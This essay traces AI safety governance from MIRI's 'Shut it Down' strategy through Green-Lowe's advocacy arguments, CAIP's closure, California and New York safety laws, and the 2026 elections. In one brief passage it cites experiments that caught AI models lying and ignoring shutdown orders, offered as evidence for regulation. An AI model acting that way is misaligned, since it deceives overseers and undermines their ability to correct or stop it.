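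By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders thought their latest research programme had largely failed. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI said it was very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology far better. If that was politically impossible, MIRI wanted them to at least build the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

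MIRI attributes its earlier reluctance to doubts about feasibility. An international halt had seemed so obviously hard to pass and enforce that, until recently, MIRI had placed much more hope in technical research. Unlike Muehlhauser, who had doubted whether achieving many policy goals would be good, MIRI gives no sign of having doubted that a halt would be good.

The public reaction in 2023 made MIRI a little more hopeful. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Later that year, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum where Senator Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Some of MIRI's staff found GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. In a poll of most of its researchers that autumn, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence, though one person expected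 it to take 52 years.

MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. It later summarised its aim as "Shut it Down". This demand is much larger than anything in Muehlhauser's list and rests on a far more confident view of the danger. If MIRI is wrong about how hard alignment is, it could spend years campaigning against a technology that researchers could have made safe.

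Some people close to MIRI disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, accepted a short-term push on policy but argued in a footnote to the update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She expected more from persuading company leaders and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. A reader worried that researchers were moving into policy too soon. This reader thought alignment might be solvable within ten years, because very few people had tried original approaches.

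### The caution that remained

Those who began proposing policies in 2023 kept some of their earlier fears. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature regulation might "risk ossification", and that timing and path dependence matter greatly. They wanted governments to develop standards and hire experts first. Governments would require licenses only for the riskiest development, and only if the evidence justified it and milder rules were not enough. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be too burdensome.

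They also still worried that rules might drive developers abroad, which could make regulation counterproductive. They suggested applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, wherever the developer is based. A company that moved abroad would still have to comply or lose its customers in that country. This protects against companies that want to sell there, but not against a foreign government that builds a model for its own use.

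Berger and Oehlsen also still fear politicisation. They want AI safety to have support from both American parties, and they are usually sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. They report that substantial uncertainty remains about how policies might affect the risks. But they now respond to it by trying different approaches and adjusting as they learn, which is close to what Flynn's critics recommended in 2017. The work they find valuable includes proposals, such as California's SB 53, to require safety practices from large developers.

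Field-building also continued. Open Philanthropy still pays for fellowships and career advice because Berger and Oehlsen think a shortage of skilled people is holding the field back. Governments that decide to test frontier models will need to hire some of those people as inspectors.

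## Whether the waiting was a mistake

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied the United States Congress for strong AI safety laws. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts from 2025, he argued that the field should have begun large lobbying efforts several years earlier and that it still put too many of its people into research. Others credit the years the field spent on research and training with much of what governments have done since. Some writers still cannot tell whether many popular policies would help.

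### Researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe's central claim was that companies have an incentive to release powerful models early, because their executives get much of the profit and prestige while other people suffer most of the harm if a model is dangerous. He thought the field already understood this problem well enough. In his view, companies would change only under outside pressure, above all from laws, and someone had to do the political work of creating that pressure.

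He estimated that the United States had more than three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He sorted people at organisations he knew by job title, using the organisations' public websites and some help from LinkedIn. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. He divided managers' time according to what their staff did. This gave 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to 1.

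Outsiders cannot easily check the figure, because he did not publish the list. Some of his choices kept the ratio down. For example, he left out British researchers, and adding the 64 he mentioned at three organisations would raise it to 4.8. But he also left out CAIP's own staff of ten, and counting them all as advocates would lower it to 3.1. Researchers clearly outnumbered advocates on any of these counts.

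That does not show that the ratio of researchers to advocates was wrong. Green-Lowe compared advocates to carpenters and researchers to surveyors, arguing that a surveyor is very useful to a thousand carpenters but nearly useless to one, who can build only a couple of houses a year however good the plan. But a badly placed house can still be lived in, whereas a campaign for a harmful law can leave people worse off than no campaign.

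Suppose each advocate does one unit of good if the field has chosen a helpful policy and one unit of harm if it has chosen a harmful one. If the field has a 55% chance of being right, each advocate does 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 units of good on average. Research that raises the chance to 65% triples that average, to 0.3. If the chance is already 85%, another ten points raises the average only from 0.7 to 0.9. Putting most people into research therefore made sense while the field was close to guessing. Green-Lowe's argument depends on his belief that the field was no longer close to guessing.

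### His answers to the reasons for delay

Green-Lowe thought deep uncertainty was reasonable only while a field's basic concepts were unsettled. Gregor Mendel could not have said which laws would protect biodiversity, but by 2025 no sensible person doubted that wetlands help. Similarly, he argued, researchers now knew why training can give an AI system goals that its developer did not intend, and experiments had caught models lying and ignoring orders to shut down. The policies he preferred all required someone other than a company's chief executive, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, to check a model that had cost a billion dollars before the company released it.

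He estimated that strict rules would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. He compared this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths. At $1 million a life, that chance is worth $1 trillion (0.001 × 1 billion × $1 million).

This shows that compliance costs hardly matter if the rules reduce the risk. But the people who had held back feared that some rules would increase it, and a law that made the same disaster 0.1% more likely would do a trillion dollars of harm. So his case depends on his answers to the ways a law or a campaign might backfire.

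| Reason for delay | Green-Lowe's answer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Developers may move abroad | They already pay high rents and taxes to stay where they are, and their experts would not want to move to China | New investment can go abroad even if the offices stay |
| Rules may go out of date | An agency can update them, and a few years of protection are better than none | A later government may weaken the agency |
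| Campaigns may divide the parties | Advocates can learn to avoid partisan language and insist on co-sponsors from both parties | Party leaders may split over AI anyway |
| Campaigns may provoke opponents | Four technology companies already had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 | A specific bill gives those lobbyists a reason to act together |
| The field lacks political skill | People learn politics by practising it | Beginners make their mistakes in front of officials they will need later |

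Readers of the series disagreed about the first of these answers. One thought that investors would gradually favour countries with lighter rules, and that American cloud companies might eventually offer Chinese models. Another replied that a company cannot escape American rules without giving up its American customers, an argument similar to the one Anderljung and colleagues made in 2023. Both could be right, since a growing share of the world's AI could still come from other countries.

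Green-Lowe also estimated that even a bill with broad support, introduced in May 2025, might not produce working regulations until October 2027, because Congress would have to pass it and an agency would then have to hire staff and write the rules. Building that support could take another three years, so companies might not change their behaviour until about 2030. On this estimate, a field that starts lobbying only when the danger is obvious would get its rules about five years later.

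### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe had an interest in his conclusion, since his first post asked readers to donate to CAIP. It still closed for lack of money. In an account of the closure, a former employee reports that staff had 406 meetings with congressional aides in two years, fewer than one for each of the 535 members of Congress. Congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to three draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power. But the employee thought nobody really knew how much good CAIP had done, because it had mainly been building relationships for a later crisis.

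The former employee blames CAIP as well as its funders. CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two founding members partly because the staff disagreed about its direction. The employee began writing in the belief that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but came to think that most would fund it if it met a very high standard.

The employee also conceded that the funders had a reason for this standard. Failed advocacy can entrench a bad law or turn a party against the cause, whereas failed research usually wastes only effort. Muehlhauser had made the same distinction in his 2020 grant calculation. The employee still thought the standard was too high, because less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy and AI was becoming a political issue whatever advocates did.

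CAIP's closure is weak evidence about whether advocacy works, because CAIP was one small group with management problems and little time to show results. The closure does show that a lack of money was still limiting ambitious lobbying two years after Muehlhauser published his policy ideas.

### What the years of preparation produced

Muehlhauser had already answered some of the complaints about Open Philanthropy in November 2024, posting as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He now thought leading AI companies needed substantial regulation, and said groups Open Philanthropy supported regularly proposed rules that nearly all of those companies opposed. But most of its AI money still went to training people and to basic research. He explained that he and his colleagues remained very unsure how large the risks were, which were worst, when they might arrive and what would reduce them.

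He also told rejected applicants not to assume that Open Philanthropy thought badly of their work, since another donor might suit them better. One reader doubted that this would help them much, estimating that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, so a project it would not support had few other sources of funding. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, though he had written that other donors declined most of the grants his organisation recommended to them.

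In another forum exchange, an Open Philanthropy employee said the funder liked advocacy but had taken a while to hire enough staff to assess it. This partly supports Green-Lowe, who thought funders had too few people with political experience.

Muehlhauser's main argument for preparation, made in a later post, was that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. His tentative examples included the international network of government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models, companies' own safety policies and the chip export controls. But he also thought a lack of political will was now the greatest barrier to effective action, which is close to Green-Lowe's diagnosis.

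The safety policies are the clearest link between the field's work and later laws. Karnofsky took leave in 2023 to study standards for AI companies, and several leading developers published documents explaining how they would handle severe risks. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on preparing governments for transformative AI, says that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act essentially make such documents compulsory. However, much of the work on company policies came after the restraint had ended. The earlier years contributed mainly by giving people like Karnofsky time to learn the subject.

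The link to public institutes is harder to trace. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has begun testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Its British counterpart has about ten times as much funding. Such institutes need the kind of specialists the field had been training since 2017. But the British institute deliberately hired researchers from leading AI companies, so much of its expertise may have come from industry.

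A draft bill in the House of Representatives also resembles the proposals of 2023. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the text, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, let licensed independent auditors check every six months whether they were following those plans, and pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. Muehlhauser had suggested independent auditors in 2023, but so had many others, and auditors are common in other industries, so the resemblance alone does not show that the drafters used his list or the research behind it.

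### Policies whose effects are still unclear

Muehlhauser's examples of progress include chip export controls, which Marsh could not classify as good or bad. Marsh's 2025 essay compares several possible futures. In the one he preferred, the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance. In others, the American government leads a race against China, or private companies race with little supervision. Export controls might help in a race, but they also encourage smuggling and push China to make its own chips, and both would make compliance with an agreement harder to check.

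Marsh explained that policies that strengthen the American position are hard to judge because they change how much each country wants a deal. In an invented example, both countries value a deal at 10, while racing is worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China. A policy then raises the value of racing to 8 for the United States and lowers it to 0 for China. China now gains 10 from a deal instead of 8, but the United States gains 2 instead of 6. The policy makes a deal more likely if China was the reluctant side, and less likely if the United States was.

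He had similar doubts about protecting data centres against foreign spies, although Muehlhauser had put security rules on his list in 2023. Strong security would make it much harder to steal a model, but it might also hide a company's progress, so that a sudden advance could happen in secret.

Marsh made two clear recommendations. He wanted Congress to create a joint committee on artificial general intelligence, with its own staff and the power to demand documents from companies. He also wanted the government to keep a register of advanced chips and develop equipment that would let data centres run approved models but not train new ones. Each would improve officials' information or keep an agreement possible, without committing the country to a race.

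The committee has since become a real possibility. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own powers. Even a policy whose benefit seems fairly clear can meet opposition unrelated to AI.

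Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate before they know which rules they need. They want reporting requirements, model testing, whistleblower protection, better security and much more hiring, but few binding limits on developers for now. They argue that governments take years to build expertise, so a government that starts once the danger is plain will probably be too late. Like Flynn, they want to postpone commitments that are hard to reverse. But Flynn wanted advocates to wait for researchers, and they want new laws immediately so that officials can start learning.

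Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost without limit, arguing that even a 5% chance of helping justifies the cost of a measure that would otherwise waste money. As with Green-Lowe's trillion dollars, this argument works only if a failed measure does no harm beyond its cost. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that regulators may use new powers too eagerly and that a government may turn those powers against its opponents.

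Winter and Bullock give an example from 2026. For years, researchers who studied extreme risks had wanted governments to have strong emergency powers over AI companies. Winter and Bullock think the Department of War then abused powers of this kind to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, so they left wider emergency powers off their own list. This is good evidence for the cautious view, because a tool that many in the field had favoured came to look dangerous once a government used it.

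### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on safety testing, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Winter and Bullock use the bill to show how quickly an early rule can go out of date. It covered only models that had cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

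California would have needed another law to lower the threshold. Under earlier versions of the bill, officials could have updated the definition more easily, but lawmakers probably added the fixed cost to reassure small companies. That compromise would have made a mistake harder to correct. Still, the law would have applied to the most expensive models, and the cheaper ones it missed would have been no less regulated than they were after the veto.

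Green-Lowe discusses an argument by the policy writer Anton Leicht that the veto might lead lawmakers elsewhere to conclude that the case for safety laws was weak, since even California could not pass a fairly modest bill. Green-Lowe replied that people would also have doubted the sincerity of advocates who warned of disaster for years without proposing a law. Later events support him on this point, because the defeat did not stop legislators from returning to the subject. Wiener tried again with SB 53, which became law, and New York passed the RAISE Act, though both laws rely mainly on disclosure and are weaker than SB 1047.

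Policies that depended on the president were much easier to reverse. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, and officials then dropped a proposed rule that would have required developers to report their safety tests. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues, the Trump administration also loosened export controls, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell more advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD. By November, members of both parties were trying to tighten the controls again. Flynn's warning that policies are hard to undo fits state laws better than presidential orders.

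### Whether AI safety became a party issue

Quiet work inside government seems to have caused some of the partisan opposition. One reader of Green-Lowe's series pointed out that the Biden administration had adopted some of the technical measures advocates offered it, and thought this alone had turned many Republicans against a previously neutral subject. The dropped reporting rule supports this, since Winter and Bullock say that it would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, and that those companies had not objected to the basic idea.

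Green-Lowe doubted that the opposition would last, because the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. He blamed advocates for relying on an order that only one party supported. If the reader was right that officials made AI safety partisan just by adopting its ideas, avoiding public campaigns gave the field little protection.

Republicans have not uniformly opposed AI regulation. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge such laws, and *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) records objections from the Republican governor of Florida and the Democratic governor of California. The administration considered stricter control in May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of faster cyberattacks. National Law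 Review reports that officials discussed requiring government clearance before companies released some frontier models.

The industry organised against regulation, as cautious people had feared. Leading the Future, the political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz had launched, had grown to $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its first major target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's law and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June. This is fairly direct evidence that passing a safety law can provoke a well-funded response.

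But supporters of regulation were raising money too. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a group backed by Anthropic and other advocates of stricter rules, spent $15 million supporting Bores, while the other side spent $8 million. Over the whole election, Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won, including Wiener. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of them were in safe seats, so the higher success rate does not show that its money was more effective.

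Bores's defeat also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilised safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. In Florida, the fund spent over $2 million on advertisements for a candidate for governor who then supported state rules that its donors opposed.

By then AI had become unpopular for reasons that had little to do with longtermists. In a November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, after a year of protests against data centres and a series of cyberattacks that used AI. Employees of AI companies had published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats campaigned against the industry and won.

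This creates a new risk that the parties will divide. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes, so an AI law will need at least four Republicans as well as the president's signature. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus led by members of both parties. Yet Trahan was reworking her bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would require companies to report more incidents and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It might reduce risk more than the June draft but be less likely to become law.

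### What the late start cost

Longtermists who started in 2023 were not too late to influence American law, since no federal or state law yet regulated the most capable models. They could still support the state bills SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Congress was slower than the states. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel 2026) found that in September lawmakers were more willing to regulate, but warned that they might not do so quickly.

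The state laws support the argument that acting first brings influence. Companies want a single federal standard, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes a lawyer who said that overriding state laws gets harder the longer Congress waits. The June draft proposed a trade in which developers would accept audits and states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how companies build models. Without the state laws, supporters of audits would have had less to bargain with. Some thought the trade gave up too much, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

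The clearest harm from the late start was that the field lacked political experience, especially among conservatives. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that most people in the field were left of centre and knew mainly left-of-centre policymakers. His team had searched for years for promising groups on the right and found only a few, and he said the field was short of good projects, not money. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' choices had kept them from meeting people who could do the work. On either account, the field had few Republican allies when Trump returned to office, and it would probably have had more if it had started lobbying both parties earlier.

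### Counterfactuals that nobody can check

Nobody can know how Congress would have responded to a campaign in 2019. Green-Lowe estimated that even in 2025 an average congressional aide had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and advocates in 2019 did not yet have ChatGPT to show them. An early campaign might have built the relationships that CAIP later lacked, but it might also have used up the field's credibility on warnings that seemed absurd at the time.

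The evidence that preparation helped is similarly incomplete. Britain set up its safety institute in the year after ChatGPT's release, when ministers might have wanted one even if Open Philanthropy had never funded a fellowship. Without the fellowships, the institute would have had to hire other people, but we cannot know how much worse they would have been.

It is also impossible to know whether louder warnings before 2022 would have started the race for advanced AI sooner. The race intensified despite the field's restraint, though the restraint could have delayed it. No one can know how SB 1047 would have changed the chance of a catastrophe either.

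Researchers could answer some narrower questions by asking the drafters of SB 53 and the House bill where each provision came from, and by counting how many people at the public institutes had been through the field's training programmes. They could also track whether developers move work out of California and New York, which would give some of the evidence on displacement that nobody had in 2017.
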